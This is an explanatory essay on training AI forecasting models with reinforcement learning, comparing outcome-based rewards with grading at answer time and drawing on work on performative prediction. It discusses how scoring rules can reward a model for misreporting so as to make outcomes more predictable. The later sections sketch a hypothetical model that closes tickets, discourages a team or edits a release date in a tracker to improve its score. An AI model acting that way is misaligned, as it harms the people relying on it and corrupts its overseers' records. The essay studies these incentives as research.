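# Training forecasting models on resolved outcomes or on evaluation at answer time

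## How a forecast is made, resolved and graded

A forecasting model is an AI system, today usually a language model, that estimates the probability of a future event. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can be based on the outcome, once it is known, or on the judgment of a grader (a person or another model) as soon as the model gives its forecast. The choice matters most when someone acts on the forecast, because the action may change the outcome.

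### From question to reward

Suppose a manager asks a model on 1 March whether a product will ship by 1 June. The question needs a rule for what counts as yes before anyone can grade the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats that rule and a resolution date as parts of the question itself. Here the rule might be that a paying customer can download the product before midnight on 1 June. Without it, people could disagree about whether a test version that reached ten customers on 31 May counted as shipping.

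The model consults the material it has, such as the project tracker and the team's record on earlier launches, and answers 70%. *Answer time* is the moment when the forecast exists but nobody has acted on it yet. The manager then reads the forecast. She may find 70% good enough and leave the plan alone, find it alarming and move two engineers over from another project, or tell the sales team to expect July, after which nobody hurries. In the last two cases, the forecast has changed the chance of a launch by 1 June. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it is about is a *performative forecast*.

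The outcome is settled by the end of 1 June, when the product has either shipped or not. *Resolution* happens when somebody checks the outcome against the rule and scores the forecast, which may be minutes or weeks later. A reward that depends on the outcome can't exist until then.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the same timeline in two stages. At answer time, the training software stores the question, the time, every web search the model ran and its results, and the final probability. At the scheduled resolution time, it looks up what happened, codes the outcome as 1 or 0, and adds the reward to the stored record. The record has no field for what readers of the forecast did between those two times. This doesn't matter for one of the paper's sample questions, about the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day, because readers can't affect the temperature, but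 the record would leave out much of the manager's story.

### The Brier score

A launch doesn't prove a 70% forecast right, and a delay doesn't prove it wrong. Over many questions one can check *calibration*: of all the events that a model puts at 70%, about seven in ten should happen. Training, though, needs a number for each single answer. The usual choice is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

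$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability and $y$ is 1 if the product ships in time and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the product ships | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Raising the forecast from 70% to 95% improves the score by about 0.09 if the product ships and worsens it by about 0.41 if it doesn't, so the extra confidence improves the score on average only when a launch is very likely.

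The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to study the scoring instead of the weather and to announce something other than what they expected. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". His version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure used here. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by forecasting 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier also warned that forecasters would gain nothing by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

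Reinforcement learning maximises reward, and a lower squared error $(p-y)^2$ is better, so trainers use the negative of the error as the reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reward each forecast with $-(p-y)^2$. A reward computed from the forecast and the actual outcome is called an *outcome reward*.

### Why the score rewards honesty, and when

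Say the model's evidence supports a probability $q$ that the product ships, and the model reports $p$. With probability $q$ the score will be $(1-p)^2$, and with probability $1-q$ it will be $p^2$. The expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right measures how uncertain the event is. It doesn't contain $p$, so the report doesn't affect it. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. If $q$ is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

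Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$. If $q$ is 70%, an honest report has an expected difference of 0.42 and a report of 100% has an expected difference of only 0.30, so a model trained on this score would learn to report 100% for every likely event. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected reward for reporting the distribution $P$ when the forecaster believes $Q$. The scoring rule is *proper* if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $P = Q$.

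The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It punishes false certainty far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0% for an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train with the logarithmic score but keep every forecast between 0.1% and 99.9%.

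The argument for honesty assumes that $q$ stays fixed as $p$ varies. That assumption fails if the manager reacts differently to 40% than to 70%, because the chance of a launch then depends on the report. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write this dependence as a function $f(p)$. Substituting $f(p)$ for $q$ above makes the term that measured uncertainty depend on the report too, so the argument no longer holds.

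It also becomes less obvious what an honest forecast would be. The natural candidate is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that $f(p) = p$. A question may have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and co-authors, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published.

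### What training does with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model's current way of answering, which gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. An *episode* is one complete run from prompt to final reward. The *reward* is the number assigned to the episode. It only determines which answers the next adjustment makes more probable, so the model need not know that the reward exists or want it.

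*Future-as-Label* uses a common procedure that draws four answers to the same question, scores each, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with a positive remainder more likely and answers with a negative remainder less likely. Suppose the four answers to the manager's question are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the product ships. The Brier rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, their average is −0.155, and the remainders are −0.205, −0.005, +0.065 and +0.145. Training reinforces the 90% answer most strongly, even if 70% was the best possible estimate on 1 March.

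A single outcome can reward luck in this way, but averaging over many questions removes the effect of luck. If products in this position ship seven times in ten, the average remainders over many such questions are −0.055, +0.025, +0.035 and −0.005, and the 70% forecast has the highest. Averaging doesn't correct for an answer that scores well because it helped to produce the outcome, since that advantage persists over many questions.

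Episodes for language models are usually short. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard setup in which one prompt and one answer make a complete episode, the reward applies to the whole answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A single step can still take a long time. The manager's question is one prompt and one answer, but the outcome reward arrives three months later, after she has reacted to the forecast. If she came back every Monday for an updated forecast, a trainer could treat the roughly thirteen exchanges as one long episode, in which one Monday's answer might be rewarded for what happens weeks later.

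### Forecasters and advisers

A pure forecaster only gives a probability. Safety researchers have long been interested in such systems, which they call *oracle AI* because they predict but don't pursue goals in the world on their own. Oesterheld and co-authors note that an oracle AI could be safer than an autonomous agent and still useful for many purposes.

An advisory model answers a broader question, such as what the manager should do to ship the product on time. It might tell her to drop the payments feature and move two engineers, and add that the chance of shipping on time will then be 85%. Advice is supposed to change the outcome, whereas any effect a forecast has on it is a side effect, so we can't object to an adviser merely for influencing the outcome. We have to ask which outcomes its advice brings about and whether the manager would have chosen them.

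Advice is also harder to score. The 85% applies only if the manager follows the model's advice. If she ignores it, nothing that happens by 1 June tests the number, and if she follows it, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. A trainer could reward the launch itself, but then a plan that exhausted the team or shipped a broken product would still get the full reward. The survey by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by covering only systems that make an explicitly scored prediction and leaving out commentary with nothing to score.

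Many real systems fall between the two, because people who read a probability generally want reasons too. In *Future-as-Label*, the model reasons at length but outputs only the final number. A manager who also sees the reasoning can check it, but she is also easier to sway, because a paragraph of argument can influence her in more ways than a percentage can.

### Settled and open questions, and the source of the reward

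The incentives a training scheme creates depend on whether the outcome had already occurred when the model answered and on whether the outcome affects the reward. A *settled question* is one whose outcome had occurred by the time the model answered, though the model was not told it. An *open question* is one whose outcome had not yet occurred.

| Training scheme | When the model answers | What fixes the reward | The manager's question as training data |
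|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on settled questions | The outcome has occurred | The forecast and the outcome | A launch from last year, with all later documents removed |
| Outcome reward on open questions | The outcome lies ahead | The forecast and the outcome | This year's launch, scored after 1 June |
| Answer-time evaluation | Either | A grader's opinion of the answer | This year's launch or last year's, graded on the spot |

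The two yes-or-no questions produce three rows in the table instead of four, because whether the outcome has occurred makes no difference to a reward that doesn't use it. *Answer-time evaluation* is therefore a single case. Its defining feature is that the grader doesn't know what happens after the answer. If a grader knows how last year's launch turned out and lets that affect the mark, the reward depends on the outcome.

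A training method can use a language model in scoring and still count as outcome reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues use one to read later news and establish whether each event happened, but it never sees the forecasts it helps to score. They contrast this with schemes in which a model judges the forecast itself, using the same information the forecaster had.

The training set in *Future-as-Label* consists of events whose outcomes were already known. The model sees only material from before a chosen cutoff and predicts as though the events had not yet happened. *Future-as-Label* describes the outcomes as "independent of the model". This is necessarily true for settled questions, because a forecast written today can't change a past event. For open questions it is an assumption, and whether it holds depends on who reads the forecast and what they can do about the event.

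Developers' labels for their methods don't always show whether the questions were still open when the model made its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues (2025) call their training "strictly online", meaning that the model meets each question once and in chronological order, but the questions had resolved before training began. *FutureWorld* collects its forecasts one evening and looks up the answers the next, so its questions are still unresolved when the model answers them.

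The question is which way of rewarding a model produces forecasts that people can rely on while acting on them. Outcome reward ties training to what actually happens, but on open questions, a forecast that helped bring about its own confirmation scores as well as one that was right without influencing the outcome. Answer-time evaluation removes that gain by fixing the reward before the outcome can affect it. But a grader who can't yet know what will happen can only judge how good the answer looks, so a persuasive forecast may score higher than an accurate one.

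## When a score paid at resolution rewards influencing the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the event. Weather forecasters meet that condition, and most of the theory takes it for granted. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

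If the condition fails, an outcome reward can pay a model for changing the event as well as for predicting it. The argument has two premises:

1. The forecast, or something else the model does, can change the outcome.
2. The trainer computes the reward from the outcome that results, influence included.

If both hold, an answer affects the expected reward through its accuracy and its effect on the event. A dishonest answer can then earn a higher expected reward than an honest one by making the event easier to predict.

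### Cases where a premise fails

A forecast can't change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, so a model gains nothing by misreporting its estimate. But forecasts can change events that depend on people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a hospital expects a patient to be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that prevents it.

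Fybish and Susnjak's review also claims, too strongly, that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. A launch forecast concerns people, but it changes nothing if it sits unread in a training database. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for a forecast to fulfil itself: someone must find it credible, someone must use it, the thing it predicts must be sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome must then occur.

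A forecast can also change the world without changing its own reward. Suppose the manager reads the model's forecast for last year's launch, which is already settled, and the low number makes her cautious about this year's. The forecast has influenced this year's launch, but the trainer scores it against last year's. Evaluating a forecast at answer time also prevents the forecast's later effects from changing its reward.

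To measure whether forecasts of a given kind change outcomes, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign yes and no predictions at random and test whether the two groups' outcomes differ. Comparing projects that got high forecasts with those that got low ones would not isolate this effect, because a competent forecaster gives high numbers to projects that were going to ship anyway.

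They also derive how many cases the test needs. If a "yes" raised the chance of shipping from 20% to 60%, the test would need about 12 launches in each group. If it raised the chance from 40% to 42%, the test would need more than 4,600 in each group, which is more than any company has. Even then, the expected difference would only just reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The formula also assumes that a prediction affects every case alike, so the test could miss the influence of a forecast that spurs some teams and discourages others.

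### The launch forecast, worked through

Return to the manager's question about the launch, and suppose that a low forecast slows the team down while a high one keeps everybody on schedule. If the model reports $p$, let the real chance of shipping be

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.$$

The chance is 20% after a forecast of 0 and 60% after a forecast of 100%. The expected Brier score is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = f(p) - 2p\,f(p) + p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2p^2.$$

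The best report is therefore 0, while the only self-consistent report (fixed point) is 1/3. The table splits each score into the penalty for misstating the chance, $(p-f(p))^2$, and the uncertainty of the launch, $f(p)(1-f(p))$.

| Report | Real chance of shipping | Misstatement | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
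| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The uncertainty term is no longer constant, because the model can lower it by discouraging the team. Reporting 0 instead of 1/3 adds 0.040 to the expected penalty for misstatement but removes 0.062 of uncertainty, so the model comes out ahead by 0.022. Meanwhile, the manager's chance of shipping on time falls from 33% to 20%, and the forecast she gets is 20 percentage points too low.

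Suppose a project in better shape has a chance of $0.4 + 0.4p$. The expected score is $0.4 - 0.4p + 0.2p^2$, which falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The self-consistent report is 2/3 and scores 0.222 again. A report of 100% scores 0.200, and the real chance becomes 80%. This time the dishonest report helps the team ship, but the manager may still regret it if the report's certainty leads her to sign a contract with a penalty for late delivery.

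The two projects have opposite effects but give the model the same gain. The uncertainty term measures only predictability, and an 80% chance of success is as predictable as an 80% chance of failure. The score favours predictable outcomes whether they are good or bad, so the arithmetic would be the same if the question were whether the product will injure a customer.

Influence over the outcome doesn't always make a dishonest report score better. If the chance is $0.3 + 0.4p$, where $p$ is the reported forecast, the self-consistent report of 50% is also the best-scoring one. Weak influence can also leave only a small error. With $0.3 + 0.1p$, the best-scoring report is about 31% and the real chance about 33%, a gap most managers would never notice. The error is also small if the manager responds to a low forecast by moving engineers onto the project, so that the chance is $0.8 - 0.4p$. The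 best-scoring report is then 56%, and the self-consistent one is 57%.

Reactions that switch on at a threshold are worse, because they can leave a forecaster with no honest answer. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct. The forecaster still gets the best Brier score by reporting exactly 50%, even though the policymakers then do nothing and many cases are certain.

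### Why the honest report is almost never the best one

These examples use convenient formulas. Oesterheld and colleagues examine whether the problem remains under other reactions and scoring rules. In their set-up, a forecaster reports a probability for each of several outcomes. The forecaster knows $f$, but the person who chooses the scoring rule doesn't. A report is *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score, counting the report's effect on the outcome.

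If $f$ is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. If a change in the report always moves the real probabilities by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, $f$ has exactly one fixed point, so there is only one honest report. Even then, another report may score better. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast that gives each outcome a nonzero probability, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an $f$ that meets this condition and has that forecast as its only fixed point, but rewards a different report with a higher score.

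They then ask how common this is. They draw $f$ at random from a broad class of smooth functions and prove that, with probability one, no report that gives every outcome some chance is both a fixed point and optimal. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question shows why. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives, for any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

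where $f'(p)$ is the rate at which the real chance moves as the forecast moves. The left side is the error of the report. It is zero only if the report is exactly 50% or if the forecast happens to have no marginal influence at exactly that point. Either would be a coincidence, and a random smooth function almost never supplies one.

"Almost never" depends on how the functions are drawn, though. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature has an $f$ that is flat everywhere, and the theorem's random draw gives such functions zero probability. So the theorem describes what to expect when a forecast has influence, but it doesn't show how many forecasts do.

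Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had proved a narrower result for two reactions to a forecast. Under *drift*, the real chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the launch example. Under *reversion*, an extreme forecast pulls the chance back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters hear that victory is certain and stay at home. Under either reaction, the honest report isn't optimal for any strictly proper scoring rule when the underlying chance lies strictly between 0 and 1 and differs from 50%. Chan's calculations show that, under drift, the forecast with the best expected score is too high when the underlying chance is above 50% and too low when it is below. Under reversion, it is too low above 50% and too high below, because a moderate forecast keeps the event predictable. Somebody who doesn't know how readers react therefore can't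 correct for the distortion by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

### How large the error gets

The equation for the best report also limits its error. A report can't be further than 0.5 from 50%, so under the Brier score the error is at most half the steepest slope of $f$. The launch example reaches that limit, with a slope of 0.4 and an error of 0.2. For any number of outcomes and any strictly proper rule that is smooth enough, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that

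$$\|p - f(p)\| \le \frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_f$ is the greatest rate at which the report changes the real probabilities, $L_G$ is the greatest rate at which an honest forecaster's expected score changes with the probabilities, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. The error is small if the forecast has little influence or if the rule penalizes misreporting heavily compared with how much it rewards predictability.

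The choice between ordinary scoring rules therefore makes some difference. With the logarithmic score, the limit for a yes-or-no question is about 0.22 times the slope instead of 0.5 times. In the first launch example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 18%, which leaves the real chance at about 27%. The manager's forecast is off by 9 points instead of 20, and her chance of shipping falls by 6 points instead of 13.

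Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, dropped 52 because the computation took more than two minutes, and found the optimal report and the fixed point for the remaining 948. The average distance between the optimal report and the real probabilities was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the distances fell between 0.042 and 0.138. They conclude that errors greater than 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting.

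I would not carry that figure over to real forecasts, because the simulation builds in a lot of influence.

In the simulation, forecasting an outcome with certainty leads to a random set of probabilities, drawn independently for each outcome. Few published forecasts influence events that much. The simulation is more useful for identifying which questions are prone to large errors. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31), which fits the yes-or-no case, where the distortion disappears at 50%.

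### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such rules by making the penalty for a misstatement grow exponentially with the probability of one of the outcomes. As a result, accuracy affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. To hold the error below 0.01 on their distance measure in the launch example, the rule must penalize a small misstatement near 67% about 110 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 50%. A model trained on it might forecast badly around 50%, where misstatements are barely penalized. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with this kind of guarantee has the same imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

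Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the product can ship on time, ship late or never ship. Many different sets of probabilities then earn an honest forecaster the same expected score. The forecaster can shift its report from one such set towards another and lose little expected score, and for some reactions to the forecast, the shift makes the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can keep the error below a certain level for all reactions of a given strength, and that for weak influence this level is at least proportional to the strength. Boeken and colleagues reach a broader impossibility result for scoring rules when nothing restricts how the forecast affects the event.

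### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

A defender of outcome rewards might reply that a self-fulfilling forecast is still accurate. There is something to this. A manager can plan around a number that matches the real chance, whatever caused the match, and Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty for that reason. But their bank-run example shows how little accuracy settles. If the newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$ of a run, the real probability is

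$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Of the three fixed points, 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The other two, 10% and 90%, both have an expected score of 0.09, even though depositors would clearly prefer one to the other.

The Brier score also doesn't keep the forecaster at a fixed point. The forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the real probability 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054. The exponential rules would bring the forecaster back close to a fixed point, but they also determine which one. If the rule's penalties grow with the probability of a run, the forecast near 90% scores best.

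The forecast error can be small even when the forecast's influence is very large. Suppose the chance of shipping is $0.033 + 0.9p$ because the team believes almost any forecast from the model. The self-consistent report is still about 1/3, but the best-scoring report is 0, which lowers the real chance to about 3%. An auditor would find an error of only three points, although the manager's chance of shipping is 30 points lower than it would have been under the self-consistent report.

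A model's score can improve because its use changed the outcome, even when nobody set out to reward influence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But they are the patients it helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before.

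*Discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk, improves here. Calibration would get worse, because the untreated patients now die more often than the model predicted, but van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that medical studies check calibration much less often than discrimination. A model that had predicted the lower survival rate from the start would have passed the calibration check too, and the patients would have been no better off.

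Self-fulfilment also removes the evidence that would expose a mistake. Mertens describes a coma patient for whom tests predict a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction comes true whether or not the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, and afterwards it is hard to tell. A trainer who scored that forecast against the outcome would give it the top score either way.

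### Influence through actions, and through the record

In all these calculations, the forecaster affects the event only through the content of its answer. A model that also writes out its reasons can have more influence, since a paragraph explaining why the payments feature is hopeless may discourage a team more than "20%" does. A model with tools can also affect the outcome through its actions. It might message the engineers or close a ticket in the project tracker before answering. If it stays on as the team's assistant until June, it can also speed up some tasks and neglect others after answering.

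A model that can take actions can improve its score without misstating anything. If it can move the chance of shipping to $q$ and then report $q$ truthfully, its expected score is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.222 at 1/3, 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, and zero at certainty. Stopping a launch usually takes less than securing one, and the score rewards both equally. Hiding the forecast from the manager made it harmless when the model could only answer, but it doesn't undo the effect of a ticket the model has already closed. Whether training would reinforce work done after the answer depends on whether the trainer counts that work as part of the same episode.

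A model could also change the record of the launch rather than influence the launch itself. Suppose the product ships on 3 June and the model changes the release date in the tracker to 31 May. If the person resolving the question reads only the tracker, a forecast of 100% earns a perfect score even though the product shipped late. Checking the outcome against a source the model can't edit, such as a customer's download receipt, would catch the false date. It wouldn't help if the forecast had delayed the launch by discouraging the team, because the receipt would correctly show that the product was late.

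A vague resolution rule can let a prediction come true without much change in the facts. Mertens separates predictions that come true because the thing itself changed from those that come true because people interpret it differently. If a patient takes a sugar pill for a hernia, "this pill will make you better" comes true whether the hernia heals or the patient only feels better. Similarly, a team might release a barely working version just before the deadline and call it shipped. A more specific rule leaves less room for interpretation, but Mertens notes that a precisely worded prediction can still fulfil itself by changing the facts.

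## Settled and open outcomes in present forecaster training

A forecaster can gain from influencing an event only if the event is still open when the forecaster answers. Developers who trained forecasters on outcomes in 2025 and 2026 mostly used questions that were already settled, so their models had nothing to gain from influencing events. FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues believe to be the first open system of its kind, trains on questions about events that haven't happened yet.

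### Four forecasters trained on settled questions

Prediction markets and news archives supply most of the settled questions. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Turtel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date before each was scheduled to close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. *Future-as-Label* uses questions generated from news articles, with outcomes taken from later coverage.

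In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster mainly on questions answered in a few words, usually a name or a place. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches a dated news archive and makes forecasts at several dates before each event resolves.

| System | Parameters in the model | Training questions | Reward | Test | Result |
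|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Negative Brier score | 1,265 later Polymarket questions | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 generated from news | Logarithmic score | 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| OpenForecaster, by Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | 52,183 generated from news and about 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus a version of the Brier score | 302 later news questions | Better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model |
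| AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 Polymarket events at 3,965 event-date pairs | Negative Brier score | 230 later Polymarket events | Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

The scores aren't comparable between rows because the questions differ in difficulty and AlphaBet uses Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster that spread probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771 on AlphaBet's test.

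Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151 on the test that Turtel and colleagues (2025) used, much better than their trained model. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The trained model's forecasts still contained some information that the prices lacked. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 on stakes of $433, with almost all of the profit coming from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

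*Future-as-Label* reports that training lowered the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus questions and by 19% on 500 test questions generated in the same way as the training questions. Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%. But the trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters but without this training, which scored 0.211 on Metaculus.

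OpenForecaster outputs an answer and the probability $q$ that it is right. The Brier part of its reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the best guess has a chance $\pi$ of being right, reporting that chance honestly earns $\pi^2$ on average. A guess with a 5% chance therefore earns 0.0025, barely more than the zero for not guessing, and a model trained on this part alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a right answer. The same guess then earns 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so an honest probability still scores best. On an open question, however, the extra point would also increase the reward for making the chosen answer come true.

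AlphaBet benefits from training on several forecast dates per event. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668 instead of 0.626 (lower is better), and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead. To find out what training had improved, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles found by AlphaBet and those found by the untrained model. The other models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

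### Why leaked answers are the main hazard

The events were already over when these four models answered, so none of the models could have raised its reward by changing an event. Turtel and colleagues also recorded every outcome for *Future-as-Label* before training began, so the model's answers couldn't affect the record. AlphaBet has an optional notebook that carries notes from one forecast date to the next, so an early answer can change a later score, but only by making the later forecast better or worse.

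The answer to a settled question already exists and may reach the model. Training then rewards finding the answer instead of forecasting it, which doesn't help when the answer doesn't exist yet. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their own text, even though the question-writing model had been instructed to avoid this. In their tests, training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made the model a worse forecaster, possibly because it learned shortcuts. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

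Search engines can leak answers too, even with a date limit. Publishers update articles after publication, and later events can affect search rankings. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the question resolved.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built the environment that AlphaBet uses to replay past events. It contains 18.8 million dated articles. A single misdated article could reveal what happened later, so they take dates from publishers' metadata where they can and otherwise use the date on which the archive's software collected the page. The proof in *ALPHABET* that AlphaBet's reward favours good forecasting assumes that no outcomes leak.

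A question's presence in a dataset can also give away the answer. Suppose a set of resolved questions, collected in July, includes some that ask whether a product will ship by 31 December. All of those resolved "yes", because nobody can confirm a "no" until the year ends. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only on questions scheduled to close before they assembled the data. They also had a language model look for news that shouldn't have been available on the forecast date. They describe both checks for the test set only, so the training questions may leak more answers.

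Finally, the model may have read about the outcome in its original training. Turtel and colleagues state that all the training events in *Future-as-Label* resolved after their model's knowledge cutoff. Their model is from the Qwen3 family, and Chandak and colleagues, who used a smaller Qwen3 model, note that it has no official cutoff. When asked, Qwen3 models most often give October 2023 or June 2024, but the developer released them only in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues tested on events from May 2025 onwards, whereas the *Future-as-Label* test begins in February, so the 27% figure is somewhat less protected against remembered outcomes.

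### Errors that need no influence

Even when nobody can affect the event, a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training procedure can distort the rule's incentives. A common version of the procedure takes a group of the model's answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of shipping and the model's answers cluster around 90%. The Brier rewards are about nine times as spread out if the product doesn't ship as if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the rare, large penalties relative to the frequent, small gains. The update then pushes the answers towards roughly 99%, according to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for AlphaBet.

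Turtel and colleagues (2025) observed this overconfidence. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how much training improves forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on settled questions with each of five strictly proper rules. The Brier and logarithmic rewards both lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. Another rule, which penalizes a small misstatement near 50% nearly 1,300 times as heavily as one near 10%, lowered it only to 0.173. The model trained with that rule had a calibration error of 0.095, compared with 0.110 before training and 0.043 with the logarithmic reward.

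This result suggests that a rule which barely penalizes errors in part of the range can produce a poorly calibrated model, which is relevant to the lopsided rules that Oesterheld and co-authors constructed to limit the gain from influence. The evidence is limited because the main comparison used one training run per rule.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

Developers avoid open questions mainly because they are slow. In their post on the model, *OpenForecaster*, its developers explain that they would have to wait at least weeks for a useful signal. FutureWorld shortens the wait by asking about events that should resolve the next day:

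1. Software gathers upcoming events from 72 websites, turns them into yes-or-no questions and removes unsuitable ones. About 2,047 candidates remain on an average day.
2. It keeps 500 of them, chosen to cover different subjects and avoid near-duplicates.
3. At 20:00, the model receives the questions. It must search the web at least once before it answers, and it makes four attempts at each question. The software stores the searches and the forecasts.
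4. At 20:30 the next day, the software fetches the outcomes. It can't find one for about 36% of the questions, usually because a website is late or an event has moved, and it discards those.
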